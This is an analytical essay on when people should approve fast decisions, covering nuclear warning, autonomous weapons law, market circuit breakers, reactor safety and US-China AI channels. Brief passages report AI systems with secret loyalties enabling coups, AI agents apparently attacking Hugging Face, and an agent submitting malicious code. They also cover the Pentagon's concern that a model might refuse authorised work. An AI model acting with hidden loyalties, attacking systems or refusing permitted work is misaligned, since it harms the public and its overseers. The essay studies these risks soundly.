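Those who want faster decisions often say that a rival will not wait. In The Cipher Brief's version, a country that requires human approval will act at human speed, while an adversary that doesn't will be orders of magnitude faster. If that advantage decides battles, restraint by one side would help the less scrupulous side win. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth took a similar view early in 2026 when he praised Elon Musk's advice to "accelerate like hell", the Lowy Institute reports.

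The argument is strongest when x is below 1, because a country facing a fast rival then does better by being fast too. A ship under missile attack is a plausible example. Copying a fast rival makes things worse when x is above 1, even if the rival is certain not to wait. The claim that a rival will not wait therefore can't justify matching its speed without an estimate of the accident risk.

The Cipher Brief piece also needs evidence for its claim that adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States. Elsewhere it says only that they may be willing to remove the human step. Such claims can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, where each country stays slow only while it thinks the other probably will. An official who announces that the race has begun gives the rival a reason to join it.

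Experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused to follow them or cheated (Breaking Defense, 2024). CNAS (2024) also recommends keeping nuclear weapons off such craft and giving them a way to signal that their operators have lost control. However, rules for avoiding collisions slow decisions very little, so this does not show that a country should also keep human approval in its missile defences even if its rival does not.

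A country can also change the game by reducing the disadvantage of being slow. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, forces that can retaliate after an attack. Suppose such forces raise the slow side's result against a fast rival from 1 to 2. Being fast as well gives 2 − x, where x is the loss from accidents, so staying slow is better whenever x is above zero. In 1960, Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to be launched at the first alarm.

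### A promise about nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first statement of its kind between the two countries. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It sets no penalty, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it, but Biden has left office and it does not legally bind later presidents. The US defence law passed in December 2024 gives the American side a somewhat firmer basis by making it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

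A mistaken automatic nuclear launch would be so destructive that both countries probably do better by keeping people in control, whatever the other does. In that case, the statement may still help by showing each country that the other understands the risk. If they were in a stag hunt, it would provide some assurance, though much less than an inspection would. If they were in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise without enforcement would do very little.

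The wording also allows very fast decisions. A president with only a few minutes to approve a launch, based on a warning that software has interpreted, would still control the decision as the statement defines it. So would the officers in Perimeter's bunker, if Hoffman is right. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal and inherited Perimeter, did not join the statement.

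## What does a person on the spot add that advance rules cannot?

A person on the spot may notice something that the people who wrote the rules did not expect, and can refuse to proceed. Supporters of human approval also argue that the law of war calls for judgement at the time of an attack, that a person should consider the case before anyone is killed, and that somebody must answer for the death. Only some of these arguments assume that people decide better than machines.

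### The officer who doubted the alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a command centre near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A screen showed the word "launch". Within minutes the system had reported five US missiles and rated the warning's reliability as "highest".

The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which draws on an interview with him, his job was to register launches and report them to his superiors. The protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's data. It set no time limit, but he knew that the longer he thought, the less time the country's leaders would have. He had no authority to launch missiles or stop a launch.

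Petrov doubted the warning for several reasons. It had passed 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure a real signal could get through all of them so cleanly. A separate group of operators, whom the protocol treated as a support service, had seen no missiles. Ground radar had not detected any either, but this proved little at first because radar could detect missiles only well after launch. He said in other interviews that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles.

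Stanislav Petrov phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. The BBC calls his decision a breach of his instructions. He told the Associated Press that he was "only 50/50", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), and 23 minutes passed before he could be sure. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

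Petrov used information that the protocol told him to set aside, along with a general idea of how a war would start. Santoro argues in his Modern War Institute essay that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a person, designers can build them into a model. That is probably true of each of Petrov's cues. A program could, for example, wait for confirmation from a second type of sensor. But designers can only program a cue that someone has already noticed, and the designers of Petrov's system had not noticed these.

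It is less clear that he prevented a war. Podvig explains that other command centres may have had to confirm an alarm before it reached the General Staff, whose duty officer would then have called the country's leaders. The leaders would probably have responded to a warning alone with, at most, the preliminary command, which launches nothing. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that they would have waited for radar confirmation. Podvig and Dvorkin know the Soviet system well, but nobody can be certain what frightened leaders would have done that autumn.

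If they are right, the Soviet Union had two safeguards that night. One was Petrov, who thought his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have reported an attack. The other was an advance rule to wait for confirmation, which worked the same way whoever was on duty.

### A record with no real attacks

Chatham House, a British think tank, says that good human judgement has averted nuclear use several times, often when someone acted against protocol. These cases are a biased sample because every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right each time. If 100 officers had each tossed a coin to decide whether to believe a false alarm, about 50 would have dismissed it by chance and been credited with good judgement.

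People also make errors, and we tend to hear about them only when somebody dies, as in the *Vincennes* case. Chatham House quotes US Air Force general James Kowalski: "The greatest risk to my force is doing something stupid."

A fairer test would give many officers a mix of realistic attacks and false alarms in exercises and compare their decisions with the computer's. The exercises would still be weak evidence of how officers handle surprises, because they could include only situations the testers had thought of. Petrov's case is good evidence that a person can catch an error the rules miss, but not of how often this happens.

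### Judging an attack when it happens

The law of war requires attackers to make several judgements. The rule of distinction requires them to tell civilians from combatants and aim only at military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that many countries have joined but the United States has not, requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

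This duty to cancel is a good argument for having a person on the spot. Suppose a commander decides at dawn to destroy a bridge because enemy tanks will cross it at noon. By eleven the tanks have turned back and refugees are crossing. A camera on the weapon might detect the refugees, but it could not show how much the attack was still worth, because that depends on where the tanks have gone and what the commander plans next. Judging proportionality also requires weighing lives against military advantage, and because the two have no common unit, faster calculation does not settle the question.

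The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that people will struggle to comply with the rules that protect civilians if they can't predict and limit a weapon's effects.

Defenders of advance rules reply that commanders already judge whole classes of attack beforehand, for example in rules of engagement or in deciding to launch a cruise missile that will take an hour to arrive. Pentagon policy also leaves room for advance judgement. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Santoro points out that the directive does not require a person in the loop for every use of force,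 or specify at what stage people must exercise that judgement. The wording permits his preference for judgement at the design stage, but "appropriate" is vague enough to allow many other readings.

Much depends on how long an earlier judgement stays valid. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour of a change that would make an attack unlawful. The chance that the commander's judgement is out of date is then about 2% after ten minutes and 65% after ten hours. An advance judgement is therefore fairly safe for a ship's gun that fires at missiles over open water for a few minutes, but much less safe for a drone that circles over a town all day looking for targets.

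The Red Cross makes a similar distinction. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The restrictions it proposed in 2021 include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, much like the limits of an action envelope. It also wants human supervisors who can intervene in time, but does not ask for a person to approve every shot at an incoming missile.

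### Does a person have to consider each death?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people must not delegate the decision to kill to an automated process, just as they must not delegate justice. A machine can't appreciate the value of the life it is about to end, although it can match sensor data to a target description.

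Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that a person somewhere must decide to use lethal force and take on the moral weight of each life lost. Otherwise, he thought, armed conflict becomes even more dehumanised.

This principle can lead to more deaths. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly kills eight people in every 100 attacks and soldiers wrongly kill ten. Insisting on soldiers would then mean two more wrongful deaths per 100 attacks. That choice could be defensible, since many people would want a judge to hear each defendant even if a statistical formula convicted fewer innocent people. But anyone who makes it should be prepared to say how many extra deaths would be too many.

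The principle also requires more than a person's approval. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man, as one of Abraham's sources described, gives the target hardly more consideration than a machine would. Heyns seems to have partly accepted this, because he objected to losing a moment of deliberation where one is feasible. His argument therefore supports deliberating over attacks on people whenever there is time, but it gives little support to an approval that someone must give in five seconds.

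Older weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually, which is another difficulty for Asaro's argument. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons are no worse for their victims' dignity than conventional ones. A supporter of Asaro could answer that an artillery officer at least decides to fire on a particular place at a particular time, or accept that much artillery fire is also wrong.

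The argument concerns only decisions to kill people. It doesn't apply to closing a valve in a chemical plant or isolating a laptop, and it applies to an anti-missile gun only because the gun might fire on a crewed aircraft misidentified as a missile.

### Who can answer for a death?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow begins *Killer Robots* (2007) with the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous weapon, able to learn from experience, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He then considers who could be responsible:

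- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong target, and the more it learns, the less its choices reflect what they wrote.
- The commander sent the weapon into battle but could not control which target it chose.
- Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for others to control but is too young to bear full responsibility.

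On the opposing view, the people who set the rules can answer for the risks they accepted. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that what matters is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports the UN's position that states and the people involved in these decisions remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. That position settles whom the law can pursue, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's question of whether blaming them would be fair.

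Holding people responsible for a weapon's mistakes seems fair when they knew the risk, as when a general approves a weapon that picks the wrong target in 2% of attacks. But if the weapon keeps learning in the field and its error rate rises to 10%, she did not accept the risk of those extra mistakes. Her army could largely solve this problem by preventing the weapon from learning after the tests and withdrawing it if its results get worse. She would then be at fault if she ignored those results. Sparrow's argument concerns weapons that develop their own ways of choosing targets, so it applies with much less force to a system like Aegis, which follows rules its crew has set.

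Criminal liability is harder to establish, because war crimes trials usually require proof of intent or knowledge, and a general who accepts a 2% error rate does not intend to hit civilians. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a partial remedy in which states would have to pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. Compensation would help victims' families, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a person should be punished.

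Having a soldier approve an attack does not automatically mean that someone can fairly be held responsible for it. If he approved it because the machine wrongly identified the target, he probably lacked criminal intent. He can fairly answer for the result only if he had enough time and information to decide otherwise. Without them, he takes the blame for something he could not control, a position known as the moral crumple zone.

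### Orders that need many people

In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had tanks in Moscow, but they needed people to carry out their orders. Officers in Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group can take or keep power without persuading many people to help. Davidson and his colleagues are most worried about systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. No such coup has happened, and the forecast is about systems more capable than today's, but the mechanism is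 plausible because it needs only machines that obey reliably.

How well refusal protects against unlawful orders depends partly on how many people are needed to carry them out. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officers, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently and any one of them can stop it, the chance that at least one refuses is about 65%. If one operator with a fleet of drones can replace all ten, and is as likely to refuse as each officer was, the chance falls to 10%.

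However, one refusal often does not stop an order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. Other officers led them instead, and he went to prison. People can also wrongly refuse lawful orders. If each of the ten officers refused 1% of lawful orders, about one in ten would fail.

A supporter of advance rules can answer that the rules can require several people's consent. The designers of the Soviet nuclear system studied how many people should take part in a launch decision, and they aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig considers it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone.

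Requiring several officials to consent does not necessarily block more lawful orders than requiring one. Suppose five officials hold keys and any three can authorise an action. If each official independently approves 90% of lawful orders and 30% of unlawful ones, the group will approve 99% of lawful orders and 16% of unlawful ones. Most of this advantage over a single official disappears if one leader appoints all five for their loyalty, because they will then tend to approve the same unlawful orders.

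Consent given in advance can also be misused. An official who agreed to autonomous drones for defending the border did not agree to using them against a crowd in the capital, and she can't refuse if nobody asks her again. The rules should require fresh consent from several people before anyone changes what the drones may attack or uses them inside the country. The equipment has to block these actions without that consent, because a leader planning a coup won't follow a written rule.

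These decisions can almost always wait a few hours, so this check on power does not require a person to approve a ship's fire at an incoming missile, only that no single person can direct the ship's weapons at new kinds of target.

### Would a better machine settle it?

Evidence that a machine makes fewer mistakes matters much more to some of these arguments than to others, though people on both sides sometimes argue as though accuracy were the only issue.

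| Reason to keep a person | Does it assume that the person decides better? | What would weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the unforeseen | Yes | Tests in which the machine handles surprises at least as well |
| Legal judgement | Partly, since the law may also require that a person makes it | An attack so short and confined that an earlier judgement still holds |
| Dignity | No | Too little time for anyone to consider the case |
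| Responsibility | No | An owner who knew the risk and could have stopped the system |
| Refusal | No | Several independent people who control the rules |

A more reliable machine strengthens the argument about refusal, because a leader who wants to misuse the machine needs other people less. But the arguments about dignity and responsibility don't justify every approval step, because a person with no time to think can't give a death due consideration or fairly take responsibility for it.

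### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest current requirement for human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. For most systems, this amounts to a person on the loop. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

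These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general law of war applies to them. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts settled on elements for a possible agreement. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, ahead of the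 convention's review conference in November.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so any one of them can block a decision. In a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by vote, 163 states had backed negotiations in October. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

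The main dispute in the United States in 2026 was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in 2025. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. In March it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

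Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but he accepts that the military must make operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Unlike Asaro's objection, Anthropic's stated objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

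The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In August a federal judge in California called it "illegal and baseless" (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing authorised work (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case.

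Although neither court was asked to decide whether a person must approve an attack, the Washington ruling matters for Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposals, which include AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. The Pentagon has a fair point that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its forces fight. But if a government can exclude any supplier whose systems might refuse an order, a refusal built in by one company will give little protection. The refusal would need to be a legal requirement for every supplier, one that the government of the day could not easily remove.

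## Can the decision be made less urgent?

People can often make a decision less urgent by changing the process around it, so they don't always have to choose between a hurried person and an unattended machine. They can build equipment that keeps things safe for a while, stop everyone at once, keep fewer weapons ready to fire, or send fewer cases to the person who decides. All of these have drawbacks, and some work only if a rival cooperates.

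### Half an hour without the operators

When a nuclear reactor's instruments detect a dangerous condition, control rods drop into the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. At first, the fuel still gives off about 6% of the reactor's full heat, enough to eventually melt the fuel, so pumps have to keep water flowing past it. Emergency pumps also start automatically.

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. The plant should need no help from its operators during that time. Western European regulators ask for the same 30 minutes at power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site.

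ONR reasons that operators are most likely to make a mistake just after something goes wrong, when many alarms are sounding and they don't yet know what has happened. The 30-minute figure is based on this reasoning, not on measurements of how long operators need. The 30 minutes start when an alarm signals that the plant needs protection. If the action the operators choose takes ten minutes to carry out, the plant has to stay safe without it for at least 40 minutes, so the tanks must hold enough water for that long.

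Operators may still act sooner. They can start a safety system early or repair one that has failed, but the equipment should prevent them from switching off a working system while the signal that started it continues.

The owner and the regulator can arrange all this themselves. It requires larger tanks and spare pumps, and it causes some needless shutdowns. A saboteur who faked the danger signal could force a shutdown and cut off the electricity, but the plant is designed to shut down safely. The NRC, which regulates US reactors, has no comparable rule. It considered criteria for operators' safety actions but closed the matter without new requirements because its staff thought better training and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

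### What the operators undid

At Three Mile Island in 1979, the automatic protection worked until the operators interfered with it. The reactor shut itself down within about ten seconds of the first fault. Two minutes later, with water escaping through a stuck valve, the emergency pumps started. Within five minutes of the first fault, the operators had switched off one pump and cut back the flow from another.

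They did this because they had been trained not to overfill the cooling system, and a gauge showed the water level rising. But the gauge measured the level in a tank connected to the reactor, while the reactor itself was losing water. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

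A lock of the kind ONR expects would probably have kept the pumps running. Extra time to think would have helped less, because a light misled the staff into thinking the valve was shut, and they took more than two hours to close off the leak. The half-hour rule is useful mainly because the machinery responds correctly during that time, whatever the operators believe.

A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. But that reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, before any damage occurred. A reactor at low power heats up more slowly after a fault, but it also produces less electricity to sell, so no owner would want to run one that way just to gain time.

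### Five seconds in Chicago

An exchange can gain time by stopping trading. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost $862 billion in value in 20 minutes, according to Bloomberg data quoted by ForexLive (2010). They then recovered most of it almost as quickly.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. In an already nervous market, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume each minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought the contracts at first, then sold them on, often to one another.

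This passing back and forth increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If traders doubled that volume by reselling to one another, it would try to sell 1,800, even though no new investors had arrived to buy them.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Slides from the SEC (2010) also date the rebound from the pause. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, after the recovery had begun, which suggests that the shortage of buyers had become a bigger problem than the original sale.

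The timing suggests that the pause probably caused the recovery, though one crash can't prove it. Five seconds was too short for anyone to think the situation through, so the pause more plausibly worked by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another while buy orders built up. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. People would then need to work out what the news meant, which takes much longer than collecting orders.

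The five-second pause covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Some briefly traded for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule for slowing trading in a falling share, but other exchanges did not follow it. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators, in their first report, suspected this mismatch had made matters worse. If only one exchange slows trading, sellers can go to others, which may have even fewer buyers. A trading halt therefore works best when it covers every exchange, which usually requires a regulator.

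### A halt that people see coming

Under rules in force since 2013, all US exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. This rule would have applied in the 2010 Flash Crash, when the index was down more than 8% at its lowest point. The first threshold at the time was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones, which fell just over 9%, so it was not reached.

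China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with thresholds much closer together.

| | United States, since 2013 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First 15-minute halt | 7% fall | 5% rise or fall |
| Second 15-minute halt | 13% fall | None |
| Market closes for the day | 20% fall | 7% rise or fall |

On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, Chinese shares fell 5% and trading stopped. Within minutes of trading resuming, the fall had reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the same thing happened within half an hour of the market opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

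The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had explained how this could happen in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Suppose an investor must raise cash today. If she sells now, she gets 2 less than she hopes to get later, but being unable to sell would cost her 10. She should sell now if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the market will close early. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor more reason to sell. After the first halt in China, investors could see that a further fall of only two percentage points would end trading for the day.

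The rule did not cause the whole decline. Investors were also worried about the Chinese economy, and shares fell much further that month after the regulator suspended the rule. But the speed of the second drop on both days fits Subrahmanyam's argument well. In March 2020, US shares reached the 7% threshold on four days but never reached 13%. This suggests that a wider gap between thresholds helps, though emergency action by the Federal Reserve makes the comparison less clear.

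Batch auctions avoid this problem because they impose the same tiny delay all day, so nobody can avoid it by selling early. A halt that comes only in a crisis rewards people who sell just before it. It also traps investors who need cash, while those with access to foreign markets can keep selling. A trader who has bet on a fall might sell heavily near the threshold to trigger the halt and frighten everyone else.

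### Missiles that take longer to launch

A country can also remove an option that has a short deadline. Leaders can launch on warning only if their missiles are ready within minutes. If crews needed a day to prepare the missiles, a leader who received a warning could not approve an immediate launch, and could use the time to find out whether the warning was real.

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and some older missiles off alert. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, without waiting for a treaty. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but this gained almost no time because crews could restore the targets within minutes. A change gains time only if it is slow to reverse, such as storing warheads away from their missiles.

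That slowness creates a danger in a crisis. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to make their missiles ready, and one starts six hours before the other. It will be ready six hours earlier, and during that time it can strike an opponent whose missiles are not ready. The US Department of Defense objected in its 2010 *Nuclear Posture Review* that an adversary might attack before American forces had returned to full alert. Preparations that one government considers a precaution may also look to the other like the start of an attack.

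Forces that can survive an attack reduce this danger too. A country with submarines hidden at sea can lower the alert level of its land-based forces without waiting for a rival to do the same. Countries without such forces would want a mutual agreement and inspections first.

Such an agreement looks distant. In November 2026, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic for now, because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the other two.

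### Somebody has to answer the phone

Hotlines save time on communication without changing the weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, US officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft in the Mediterranean were going to help the USS *Liberty*, a US ship that Israel had attacked. Without the message, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flights for an intervention in the Arab-Israeli war.

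A message is useful only if it reaches the people who need it. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who raised an alarm that went as far as President Boris Yeltsin. The other side may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

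In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their announcements were nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

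Much of the work comes before anyone can send a useful alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, which would probably require technical staff. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

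The attack on Hugging Face shows why the reporting rules matter. OpenAI took nine days to find that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Washington could not have told Beijing anything useful until then. But Beijing could have used the channel to ask, which might have prompted American companies to check their logs sooner.

A government could also misuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident, so that its victim waits. Suppose nine in ten such intrusions are accidents, governments always report their accidents, and half of deliberate attackers claim an accident. Receiving such a message then raises the probability of an accident from 90% to only about 95%. Details that the victim can check, such as the addresses the agents used, would be more convincing. But these details might reveal secrets, and Triolo thinks the channel's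 survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

Progress since September has been mostly verbal. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let each side alert the other directly (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

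Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep a person involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. Like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, the promise does not give the person any more time. In the VOA article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions people must make.

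### Fewer cases for the reviewer

When a reviewer has too many cases, the people running the process can let fewer in. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how open-source software changed once AI made code quick to write. OpenClaw, an AI agent project, had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting for a decision. Pi, a framework for building such agents, automatically closes proposals unless they come from people its maintainers trust, and sometimes stops taking any contributions for a while. At the end of January 2026, the data-transfer project curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws, after worthless AI-written reports had overwhelmed its reviewers.

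A modest limit on new arrivals can shorten waits considerably. For the engineer in the earlier queue example, cutting arrivals from 11 an hour to eight would shorten the average wait from 60 minutes to 15. Clearing an existing backlog requires a stricter limit. Suppose a project can review 50 changes a day and wants to clear 2,500 old ones within 100 days. It can accept only 25 new ones a day until then.

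Maintainers can impose such a limit without anyone's permission, but they lose good work from strangers. Demir, the student who exposed the Mythos 5 agent's malicious code, was a newcomer. A project that accepted changes only from trusted people would have shut out the agent. If it had also blocked comments from strangers, it would have missed Demir's warning about a trusted account's similar code. A patient attacker can get past the limit by earning trust first, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils. If the limit is a fixed number per day, an attacker can also fill it with junk.

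Ronacher doubts that throttling will be enough if code keeps getting faster to write. He notes that in the textile industry, speeding up each step moved the bottleneck to the next, and he expects pressure to let machines review code as well. But he thinks he will remain a bottleneck as long as he is accountable for the software.

In an emergency, people have less control over which problems they face. Operators at a chemical plant can't turn away a leak, but engineers can design the alarm system so that one leak doesn't set off 20 alarms. In the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 alarms sounded, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Grouping related alarms would have given them fewer to read, but it might have hidden an important one.

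### When nobody can make more time

People can gain time most easily when they set the pace and can keep the situation safe while they think. A software company can release an update in stages, and plant operators can close a valve provisionally. The crew near Cali could have gained time by refusing the new approach, but once they were close to the mountain it was too late.

Rivals can more easily wait together when they share a regulator, as exchanges do, than when neither can see the other's software. An enemy who is already attacking has no reason to wait and will look for ways to use the delay. For example, if a defence always takes ten minutes to confirm a threat, the enemy can look for an attack that does its damage sooner.

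A defender can sometimes gain time by detecting the attack earlier. If a ship detects a low-flying missile 30 kilometres away, and the missile travels at 300 metres a second, the crew have 100 seconds to respond. If a radar aircraft detects it 200 kilometres away, they have 11 minutes, enough to call headquarters and check whether the target might be friendly. But the aircraft is expensive, and the enemy may shoot it down first. The enemy can also buy a missile five times as fast, which cuts the 11 minutes to just over two. If the crew detect that missile only at 30 kilometres, they have 20 seconds, which is only enough time to follow a rule they already have or let the ship's computer fire.
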